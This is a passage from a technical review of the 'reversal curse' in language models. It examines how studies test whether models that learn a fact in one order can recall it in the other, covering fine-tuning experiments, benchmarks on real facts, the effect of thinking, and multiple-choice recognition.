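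The 12 runs together make even a faint link look less likely, because the random name was more probable in 11 of them. But the runs aren't independent, since they all use the same 30 facts. The comparison may also be biased. The random names came from the fine-tuning data, and if some belonged to people whose names came last in the training sentences, the tendency that Lampinen and colleagues observed would have made those names more probable. A better test would use many more facts and take the wrong names only from people whose facts appeared in the same order in training.

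### Reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with instructions instead of facts. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained one group of Llama-1 models on instructions that gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and another group on instructions that gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn to carry out the instructions.

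The researchers then asked the other 100 questions. Both groups received the same prompts and had to produce the same answers, so only the order inside the training instruction differed. Every model size scored above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. The few correct answers in the second group may not reflect a learned link, because a model that answers a question about children's books with any children's book it saw in training will sometimes be right.

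### Biographies learned from scratch

A model might store facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts learned in its main training run. Allen-Zhu and Li addressed this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. One, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT.

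For half of the people, training also included converse questions with their answers, such as one asking for the name of the person born on a certain date. The test used the same ten kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data. One of the hardest kinds gave only a birth date and asked for the full name, although several people might share that date. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

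Accuracy was near zero on every kind of question, including the easiest. It remained near zero when the researchers mixed the questions into the main training run, and when they gave each person five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order. Larger models trained on biographies of up to 50 times as many people did no better.

Varied wording did help with forward questions, which give a person's name and ask for a fact. After fine-tuning on questions about other people, models that had seen one biography per person answered only 9.7% of forward questions correctly, while models that had seen five shuffled biographies per person answered more than 96.6%. The extra biographies still didn't enable the models to retrieve a person's name from the facts.

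The models could name a person from their attributes only when the training biographies put some attributes before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the question then follows the training order, so it is no longer a converse question.

They also tested GPT-4 on a real text whose order is certain, Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. In 2023 the model could give the next sentence 65.9% of the time, but the preceding sentence only 0.8%. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the new number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so every step follows an order that appears in the model's training data.

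Evidence from other large models also suggests that the effect isn't limited to fine-tuning. In a study published at about the same time and cited by Berglund and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model had to produce B after A, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A.

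### What the training loss leaves out

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For a sentence of the form "A r B", the loss of an autoregressive model is

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(r \mid A) - \log p(B \mid A, r).$$

No term contains $p(A \mid B, r^{-1})$, the probability of a correct answer to the converse question.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe this as a failure to learn the same joint probability in more than one order. A network can fit $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)$ perfectly and still get $p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$ wrong, although the two should be equal. In a simple test with made-up key-value pairs, their autoregressive model found values from keys 100% of the time and keys from values 0% of the time.

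The lack of a loss term for the converse can't fully explain the failure, because the loss also has no term for paraphrases the model never sees, yet GPT-3 answered new wordings of forward questions well. A full explanation has to account for why training on a sentence helps with other wordings but not with the converse.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change how the network represents A so that the representation includes information about B. The model can then draw on this information for any question that mentions A, whatever its wording. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but it would not improve the prediction the model is making at that moment.

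### Why the weights become asymmetric

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the weights of simplified models during training to see whether this happens. The simplest model has a separate weight for each ordered pair of tokens. Training it on "A B" raises the weight from A to B and leaves the weight from B to A unchanged, as in the one-layer model that Jeon and colleagues analyse.

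This also explains why training on other facts in both orders doesn't help such a model. Training on "C D" and "D C" changes the weights that start from C and D, but the model can't learn a general rule about reversal because it has nowhere to store a rule that applies to every token.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for models that represent each token by a long random vector, where different tokens do share weights. Let $L$ be the training loss and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on one pair in the order that training left out. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, with long enough vectors and a suitable starting point,

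$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

holds with high probability at every time $t$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value. The right-hand side is then $0.001^{0.01} \approx 0.93$, so the loss on the reversed pair is still at least 93% of what it was at the start. The model has learned its training data almost perfectly and has made almost no progress on the converse.

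They also prove that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models, stays at chance on the converse. To test whether this holds for deeper networks, they trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs of made-up entities in both orders and another 60 in one order only. After 3,000 passes through the data, its predictions for the 60 missing directions were no better than chance, and the corresponding weights were still close to zero.

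Transformers can sometimes infer the converse of a fact, and the theory does not rule this out. Wang and Sun trained standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers on facts about entities, each represented by a single learned vector instead of a name. Training included some facts in both orders and others in only one. They scored the models on the missing directions by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. The best scores during training ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, and even one-layer models did well.

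Each of Wang and Sun's entities took part in facts about six relations, so it could be the answer in one training fact and the starting point in another. This is one difference from the proof, where a test entity that has been an answer has never been a starting point. It can't be the only reason for the success, because *Latent learning* describes models that failed even with about 20 training facts per entity.

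When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname, standard transformers scored 0.0% on the missing directions. So their success with single vectors doesn't contradict the failures on invented celebrities and biographies, where the model has to read and write names.

In the more recent *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, adding tautologies such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the training data raised a one-billion-parameter model's converse accuracy from near zero to about 50%. The tautologies don't identify Alice's husband, but they train the model to produce her name as an answer. This fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that models pass converse tests only if training makes them predict the entity that the fact starts with.

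### Controls for a clean test

A model can fail converse questions for reasons unrelated to how it stores the fact. Four controls help to exclude them.

- **The forward question in new wording.** If the model can't answer this either, its failure on the converse says little about direction. With only one biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuned models failed about 90% of forward questions, so a converse test on those models would have shown almost nothing.
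- **The converse question with the fact in the prompt.** A correct answer shows that the model understands the question and can invert the relation. The invented names should look like real ones, because Lampinen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that accuracy in context fell when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.
- **Other facts trained in both orders.** These show the model what a converse question looks like and that the two relations belong together.
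- **A random-answer baseline.** Chance is not always zero, as the 3.3% for celebrity names shows. The wrong names in the comparison should have appeared as often as the correct one, and in the same position. The tester should also put the questions to the model before training, to check that it can't guess the answers.

Kitouni and colleagues tested whether training on both orders teaches a model to reverse every statement. They used chains of three entities, A to B to C, and asked which entity came before or after B. When they trained a model on the chains and reversed copies without marking which was which, it named the entity on the wrong side 44% of the time. The error disappeared when they marked the reversed copies.

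Berglund and colleagues used a stricter baseline in a further test on Llama-1. They trained the model on 30 wordings of one celebrity fact with the name first, then measured how well it predicted the name after the correct description and after descriptions of other people. It predicted the name equally well in both cases. A tester who checked only the correct description might have mistaken a general increase in the name's probability for a converse link.

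### What putting the fact in context restores

Lampinen and colleagues explain the in-context control through latent learning, which is learning something that is of no use at the time. The idea comes from experiments on rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water they needed.

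For their example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle", Lampinen and colleagues predict no such latent learning in the weights:

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | From the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | correct | correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | correct | wrong |

Together, the three correct answers would show that the model has stored something about the fact and can invert the relation, but can't use the stored fact to answer the converse question.

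To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 relations among 1,000 made-up entities. The training data also included the reverse of 19,800 of these relations, and one in eight training sequences gave a relation in both directions so that the models could learn to invert relations in context. The models learned the forward relations and could invert one when it was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reverse relations missing from the training data.

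The researchers then trained models with a retrieval system, which added documents from the training data to the prompt. They included at least one relevant document and filled the rest with unrelated ones. These models answered the 200 missing questions well. Adding only unrelated documents gave little benefit, so the improvement came from having the relevant fact in the prompt.

Retrieval is useful in practice if the system can find the right document, but a tester who wants to know what is in the weights has to turn off any search tools.

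Models can also fail when the right document is in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training sequences that gave a relation in both directions, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%, even though the models had trained with retrieved documents. A model has to learn to invert relations in context. If it fails the in-context control, it may not have learned to do this, and its failure on the converse question is then little evidence about how it stored the fact.

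## Testing facts that existing models have already learned

Experiments with invented people don't show how often the reversal curse affects real facts. A large model's training data usually mentions a famous person many times, and some of those texts probably state the facts in the converse order. Testers have to ask about real facts to find out how much of a model's existing knowledge it can recall in only one direction.

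### Celebrities and their parents

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then prompted GPT-4 ten times to name a child of the parent, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs.

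The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked for, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its forward score on those pairs is necessarily 100%, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. The paper also gives a converse score of 28%, which is probably the average over the ten tries.

A one-way record is only one possible cause of this gap. Selection could also contribute, because the researchers kept only pairs with a correct forward answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky. But selection alone can't explain a score as low as 33%. If GPT-4 could answer 79% of questions in each direction, it would fail on 21% of the converse questions. Even if all of those failures were among the selected pairs, it would still answer the converse question correctly for 73% of those pairs.

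The parents' obscurity is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between directions. The forward question names Tom Cruise, while the converse names his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who appears much less often in training text. Some parents also share their names with many other people. Kahana describes a similar effect in human memory experiments where people learned adjective-noun pairs, and the noun was the better cue whichever word came first. A difference between directions can therefore come from the items themselves rather than the order in which they were learned.

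GPT-4 may also have declined to answer, since OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. The prompt made declining easier by telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it had no answer. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 base models, which had been trained only to continue text, not to refuse questions. They measured the probability each model assigned to the correct name. Every Llama-1 model was much better at naming parents than at naming children, so privacy refusals can't be the whole explanation.

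The Llama-1 test also weakens the selection objection, because GPT-4's answers rather than Llama-1's determined the list. It doesn't address obscurity, since the parents' names were probably rare in Llama-1's training text too, and it doesn't show how often that text put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative and note that a slightly different prompt might raise the scores.

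### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to build WikiProfile, the benchmark behind their distinction between empty shelves and lost keys. Most large models have probably seen these articles in training, so the order of the names in an article is a reasonable guess at the order in which a model learned them. Unlike the facts in the celebrity test, those in WikiProfile weren't selected because a model answered the forward question correctly.

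The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the introductions of 10,000 articles and write questions about them. Gemini used Google Search to find questions with more than one right answer, and the researchers dropped any fact that had such a question. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

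| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Name the bassist after reading the article up to the point where his name appears |
| Open forward | 2 | Name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians |
| Open converse | 2 | Name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with the three musicians |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer each of the four open questions by choosing from four options |

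In one encoding task, the model completes the article's sentence, and in the other it answers a question placed after the same text. Each direction has two open questions, one worded much like the article and the other more conversational.

Some converse questions needed an extra detail to have only one answer. For example, the question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival (*There's Still Tomorrow*) also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. These details make the converse questions easier, so WikiProfile may understate the difference between directions.

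Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is working text that a model generates before its answer. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, for about 4.5 million answers in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

The grade leaves out answers that are too vague to judge or that decline the question. A model passes a question if the grade exceeds 0.5. For a fact $f$, let $E_f$ be the two encoding tasks and $Q_f$ the four open questions. The definitions are then:

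- The model encodes $f$ if it passes at least one encoding task without thinking: $\exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$.
- The model knows $f$ if it passes all four open questions: $\forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$.

Calderon and colleagues chose "at least one" for encoding because a single success shows that the model has stored something. They chose "all" for knowledge because knowledge of a fact should let the model recall it in any wording and in either direction.

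Part of any gap between encoding and knowledge comes from this choice of definitions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of them, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real results on the same fact aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller.

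### How much the models encode and recall

The two definitions sort facts into five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for three models. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller Google models with downloadable weights.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
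| Recall failure | yes | no | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts despite having encoded them. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5: it encoded 92.1% of the facts and recalled 57.0% without thinking.

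Larger models mainly improved at encoding facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The large model had stored many facts that the small one hadn't, but couldn't reliably produce them.

Popularity also affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second.

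On facts they had encoded, all the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on converse questions than on forward ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both forward questions for 82.9% of these facts and both converse questions for 74%. The gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on converse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. But a model might pass these converse questions by checking each option against a fact it has stored in the forward direction.

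Much of the difference between GPT-5's 74% on WikiProfile and GPT-4's 33% on the celebrity test may come from the questions. The celebrity test's converse questions named parents who are mostly known only through their children. In WikiProfile, the answer to a converse question is often the subject of its own Wikipedia article, and the question may contain further clues. Published converse results on real facts appear to stop with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so it's unclear how large the gap between direct and converse questions is in more recent models.

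### What the encoding test leaves out

Both encoding tasks run in the forward direction, so a model can pass them with only a one-way link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson. If it then fails the converse questions, WikiProfile classifies the fact as a recall failure, even though the weights may contain no link from Paterson to the band.

When a model completes the passage but can't answer the forward question, Calderon and colleagues have good evidence of a recall problem, because both tasks require the model to produce the same name from the same side of the fact. This happened for 17% of the facts that GPT-5 encoded. When the model fails only the converse question, a recall problem and missing knowledge explain the result equally well. Such cases made up 40–50% of the facts that the larger models encoded but didn't know without thinking.

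Calderon and colleagues left out a converse encoding task because the surrounding text often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. A tester could instead look for passages that state the fact in the other order, such as a biography of Paterson that names him first and the band later. If the model completed such a passage correctly, that would show it had stored a link from the bassist to the band. But it might have learned that link separately, from the biography itself, so success wouldn't establish a shared record.

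### What the phrasing test can detect

Calderon and colleagues compared the success rates for the two wordings of each question type. They ran 104 tests, covering four pairs of wordings and 13 models with and without thinking, and corrected for multiple comparisons. None of the differences was significant, but answers that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in a success rate.

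The tests could also miss small differences in the averages. With 2,150 facts per wording, a success rate near 80% and a test that treats the two sets of results as independent samples, a single difference would have to be about five percentage points to remain significant after the correction. A test that paired the results fact by fact could detect smaller differences. GPT-5's nine-point gap between directions exceeds that threshold, so wording probably affects the average score less than direction does, but it may still matter a lot for particular facts.

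To see whether the wording affects the result, a tester could count how many facts pass in one wording and fail in the other. Some facts would switch by chance, because each grade rests on only eight answers. Asking each question again in the same wording would show how many switch by chance.

### Whether the two directions succeed on the same facts

The published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of whether a model that recalls a fact forward is also likely to recall it backward, which can't be determined from the nine-point gap in the averages. GPT-5 knew 61.6% of all facts directly and encoded 95.3%, so it passed all four open questions for about 64.6% of the facts it encoded. Combining this with the 82.9% for forward questions and 74% for converse questions gives the second column of this table.

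| Result without thinking | GPT-5, encoded facts | Independent directions | Two groups of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions correct | 64.6% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Forward only | 18.3% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Converse only | 9.4% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| Neither | 7.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |

The third column shows the results expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other. GPT-5 got both directions right or both wrong somewhat more often than expected.

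Yule's $Q$ measures the strength of this association. If $a$ is the share with both correct, $d$ the share with neither, and $b$ and $c$ the shares with only one correct, then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}.$$

The measure is 0 when the two results are independent, and 1 when at least one of the mixed outcomes never occurs. For GPT-5 it is about 0.5. Kahana used it for human memory of word pairs and found an average of 0.91 when the direction changed between two tests.

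This comparison alone does not show that people have shared records and GPT-5 has separate ones. Kahana warned against relying on the value of $Q$ by itself, because many things can raise or lower it. For example, if someone pays more attention to some pairs than others while studying, the results of any two later tests will be more alike. He therefore also tested some pairs twice in the same direction. The average $Q$ for these pairs was 0.88, so changing direction did not make the two results less alike. This is his main evidence for a single two-way association.

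The equivalent test for a language model would compare results from two wordings of the forward question. If these agreed no more closely than forward and converse results do, a $Q$ of 0.5 would be compatible with a shared record that the model retrieves unreliably. If they agreed much more closely, the direction of the question would itself affect the results. WikiProfile has two wordings in each direction, so its answers are enough to make this comparison.

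How often a fact appears in the training text also complicates the analysis. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical model with two independent records for each fact. Half of its facts are well known, and it has a 98% chance of answering correctly in either direction. The other half are obscure, and its chance is 68% on the forward question and 50% on the converse. Combining the two groups gives a $Q$ of 0.53 and almost exactly reproduces GPT-5's results.

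The gap between the imaginary model's two groups is larger than the gap measured using page views. The imaginary model gets both directions right for 96% of well-known facts and 34% of obscure ones, whereas Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% in the most popular fifth and 63% in the least popular. But page views measure only how popular an article is, and a popular article can contain an obscure fact. Computing $Q$ separately for facts of similar frequency would reduce the problem, if the tester could estimate how often the training text mentioned each fact.

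A low correlation is also ambiguous. Popov and colleagues describe an experiment by Rehani and Caplan in which some words belonged to two pairs. The correlation between tests was lower for these words even when both tests ran in the same direction, apparently because the pairs interfered with each other during recall. Famous people and places appear in far more than two facts, so similar interference could lower the correlation even in a language model that had a shared record.

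*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) also scores forward and converse questions as pairs. Its score is in effect the share of pairs with both answers correct, out of those with at least one correct. The printed formula inverts this ratio, but only this version fits the paper's statement that a higher score means more robust memory. Models scored much higher on general knowledge than on facts specific to one language and its culture.

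The paper attributes this to more thorough coverage of general knowledge in the training text. But higher accuracy would raise the score even if the two directions were unconnected. GPT-5's score on the encoded WikiProfile facts would be 70%, and it would be 64% if success in one direction were independent of success in the other, with the same success rates.

### How thinking narrows the gap

With thinking, GPT-5 recalled 12 percentage points more of its encoded facts in the forward direction and 19 points more in the converse direction, so the gap between the two directions fell from 9 points to 2. These figures count the facts that GPT-5 gained through thinking but not any that it lost.

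Thinking helped more on converse questions partly because GPT-5 failed more of them to begin with. Without thinking, it failed forward recall for about 17% of encoded facts and converse recall for 26%. Thinking recovered similar shares of these failures, roughly 70% of the forward ones and 73% of the converse ones. The gap between forward and converse recall shrank because few failures of either kind remained.

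Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored. Among facts that models trained to think couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those they had encoded and at most 20% of those they hadn't. It also made their correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, which would be surprising if thinking only produced more varied guesses. Consistency got worse for most Gemma 3 models, which the researchers simply prompted to reason step by step.

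Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps models answer questions that need no chain of reasoning. They used models whose thinking they could turn on or off, and asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. Thinking raised this rate for every model, nearly doubling it in some cases, so it helped models produce correct answers that they rarely gave without thinking, even over many samples.

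Part of the gain came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. More filler helped only up to a point (about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA-Verified), and no amount matched real thinking when the researchers allowed the model many attempts.

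The content of the thinking accounted for much of the rest. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement revealing the answer and put the remaining facts into the prompt with thinking turned off. The model again named Birendra, but it failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length. Across both question sets, lists of related facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

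False facts that a model recalls while thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

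These experiments didn't compare forward questions with their converses, and thinking could help with a converse question in another way. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and recall the bassist of each, reaching Love and Money using only the forward link from the band to Paterson. The question's mention of Friends Again would make this easier by suggesting which bands to consider.

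In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) observed this strategy with planted facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, with each name before its description. They also trained it to output random names from the set, so that it couldn't fail the converse questions simply because it had never produced those names. They then trained it to reason about its stored facts, first with example traces from another model and then by rewarding correct answers.

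The trained model named the celebrity from the description well above chance, but it did so by proposing names and checking what it remembered about each one. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that thinking didn't let it invert the facts directly. The checking was unreliable, and accuracy stayed well below what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt. On a second set of planted facts, about categories and their properties, thinking worked much better when the model could reach the answer through other facts than when it had to invert a fact directly.

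This gives a second explanation for the smaller gap in GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking mostly helps with encoded facts, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a model can check a candidate only if it has stored the forward fact. They also argue that the questions need no multi-step reasoning. That is less persuasive for converse questions, because a model with a converse link may need no intermediate facts, but a model with only the forward link has to search.

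The filler experiment suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations. A tester could give a model converse questions with its thinking replaced by meaningless text of the same length, so that it couldn't write down candidates. If the gap still narrowed as much as with real thinking, a written search could not be the cause. If it narrowed only when the model could list names, the improvement would be weak evidence for a converse record. Reading the original thinking would also help, because it would show how often the correct name first appears as one candidate among several.

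## Multiple-choice questions: recognising an answer the model cannot produce

A multiple-choice question gives a model the candidate names that it would otherwise have to produce. Models that fail open converse questions often do well in this format, and some researchers conclude that these models hold the fact in both directions. Questions about invented people test this conclusion more cleanly than questions about real people.

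### The same facts in two formats

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reused Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Lin, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the name-first and description-first sets together, with 30 people in each. They then asked about each person in both directions, using both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options came from the same group of 30, so all four options had appeared in the same position in the training sentences.

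For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. For multiple choice, it is the share of replies that pick the right option. LLaMA3-8B scored as follows, averaged over three training runs:

| Order in training | Model has to find | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the description, given the name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | the name, given the description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
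| Description first | the name, given the description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | the description, given the name | 4.9% | 28.1% |

For name-first facts, the model could hardly ever produce the name but usually recognised it. For description-first facts, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", it usually wrote the right name when asked openly, but picked that name from a list only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. It would have done far better by answering the open question first and then finding its answer in the list. These description-first results don't fit the explanation that the name-first results alone would suggest, which is that the model has a two-way association that the open question fails to reach.

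Five other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters behaved the same way. They picked the correct name from four options for 65–75% of name-first facts, but scored 22–29% on description-first facts in both directions. Two 70-billion-parameter models showed the same split, as did models trained on invented book titles and plots. Training for 20 passes through the description-first data instead of three didn't help, and neither did practice on multiple-choice questions about other invented people.

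### Why recall might start from names

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a thinking bias. When a question concerns people, they argue, the model starts from the names in the prompt and recalls what it has learned about each. This works for questions in either direction if training put the name first. If training put the description first, the model can't recall the descriptions from the names, so the options don't help it. Consistent with this, multiple-choice scores are high where the model can recall a description from a name (94.4%) and low where it can't (4.9%), and the direction of the question makes little difference.

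To look for the bias in the models' written reasoning, the researchers told four models to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an option, then counted how often the subject of that fact was a name. When the question gave a description, the only names in the prompt were the four options. Even so, the written fact had a name as its subject in 82–97% of cases for name-first facts and 71–89% for description-first facts. Before any fine-tuning, the chat models did the same in 91–98% of such questions about real celebrities.

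These counts are weaker evidence than they look. English sentences about people usually start with the name. Lin and colleagues sampled Wikipedia sentences that mention a person and found that the subject was a name in 77% of them. A model might therefore write a name first out of habit, however it found the answer. It might also have chosen its answer before it began writing. In one example, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", although the training text named Uriah Hawthorne, and picked him without writing any comparison of the four people.

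Writing the fact down also changed the scores. On name-first facts, LLaMA2-13B improved from 67% to 96% when it had to find the description, but fell from 70% to 49% when it had to find the name. This is probably because a question with one name lets the model write that person's description and match it to an option, while a question with four names makes it pick one before it has recalled anything. On description-first facts, its score for finding the name rose from 28% to 44%. Lin and colleagues stress that name-first facts still scored higher, but the gap in finding the name shrank from 42 points to 5. The written steps are therefore an imperfect guide to how the model answers without them.

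The other evidence for the bias comes from inside the network. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. For head $h$, let the matrix $A_h$ record how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the model's answer. The saliency of each link is the corresponding entry of

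$$I = \left|\sum_h A_h \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A link scores highly if the model uses it and a small change to it would affect the answer.

Lin and colleagues used saliency scores to compare the links that run from names and from descriptions to the position where the model writes its answer. In the middle and later layers of LLaMA2-7B and 13B, the links from names scored higher. This is unsurprising when the options are names, since the model has to choose among them, but names also scored higher when the question contained one name and the options were four descriptions. However, the scores are averaged over the tokens in each phrase, which could favour short names over long descriptions. Saliency also only estimates which links matter, without changing them to see whether the answer changes.

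### Answering a converse question with a forward link

If a model recalls facts starting from names, it can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without any link from the description to the name. It can take each name in the options, work out how well that name predicts the description in the question, and choose the name that predicts it best.

Let $d$ be the description and $a_1, \dots, a_4$ the four names. Bayes' rule gives the probability that name $a_i$ is the right one:

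$$p(a_i \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid a_i)\,p(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} p(d \mid a_j)\,p(a_j)}.$$

Suppose all four names are equally likely beforehand, so that the terms $p(a_i)$ cancel. Suppose also that the model gives the description a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.01 after each wrong one. The right name then has a probability of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 97\%.$$

This calculation uses only numbers from the forward direction, so the model could give the name a probability close to 1 even if it stored no record of the converse.

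Real descriptions are many words long, so their probabilities are much smaller, but only the ratio matters. If the right name makes the description $k$ times as probable as each of the three wrong names does, the right name's probability is $k/(k+3)$. If LLaMA3-8B picked names in proportion to these probabilities, a ratio of about 11 would be enough to produce its score of 78%.

In principle, a model could also use its forward links to answer the open question. With all 30 people from the group as candidates and the same forward probabilities, the right name would have a probability of $0.9/(0.9 + 29 \times 0.01) \approx 76\%$. But an open question contains no names to start from, and a model that answers immediately cannot list them first. That would explain a score of 2.7% without assuming a hidden converse record.

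This explanation requires the model to check several candidates before it writes anything. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that Llama-70B can do something similar when it picks the one fruit, or the one actor, from a list. If the list comes before the question, a small set of attention heads compares each item with the criterion. Disabling 79 of these heads, less than 2% of all the heads in the model, cut accuracy to 22.5% on object questions the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 99.6% after disabling 79 random heads.

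If the question comes first, as in Lin and colleagues' test, the model mostly uses another method, marking each item as a match or not as it reads it. To show this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the internal representation of one item with a copy from a different prompt, in which that item was the right answer. The model then chose that item, although it fitted neither of the questions in the experiment. Picking out an actor requires recalling a fact from a person's name, so the model already has the mechanism needed to check candidates. These experiments did not test whether it applies this mechanism to facts learned in a short fine-tuning run.

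Another result suggests that success on multiple-choice questions depends more on seeing the names in the prompt than on having a converse link. Lampinen and colleagues also made their fine-tuned model choose among four of the invented names, but they compared the names' probabilities without listing them in the prompt. The score was near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so narrowing the choice to four names doesn't help by itself. However, the two studies used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues' wrong options could include names that the model had learned to produce as answers. A cleaner comparison would keep the model and the four names fixed and vary only whether the prompt lists them.

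The other result comes from an attempted remedy. Lin and colleagues retrained the LLaMA2 models with a method from Lv and colleagues that makes them predict hidden words from both sides. LLaMA2-7B could now name a person from the description in an open question:

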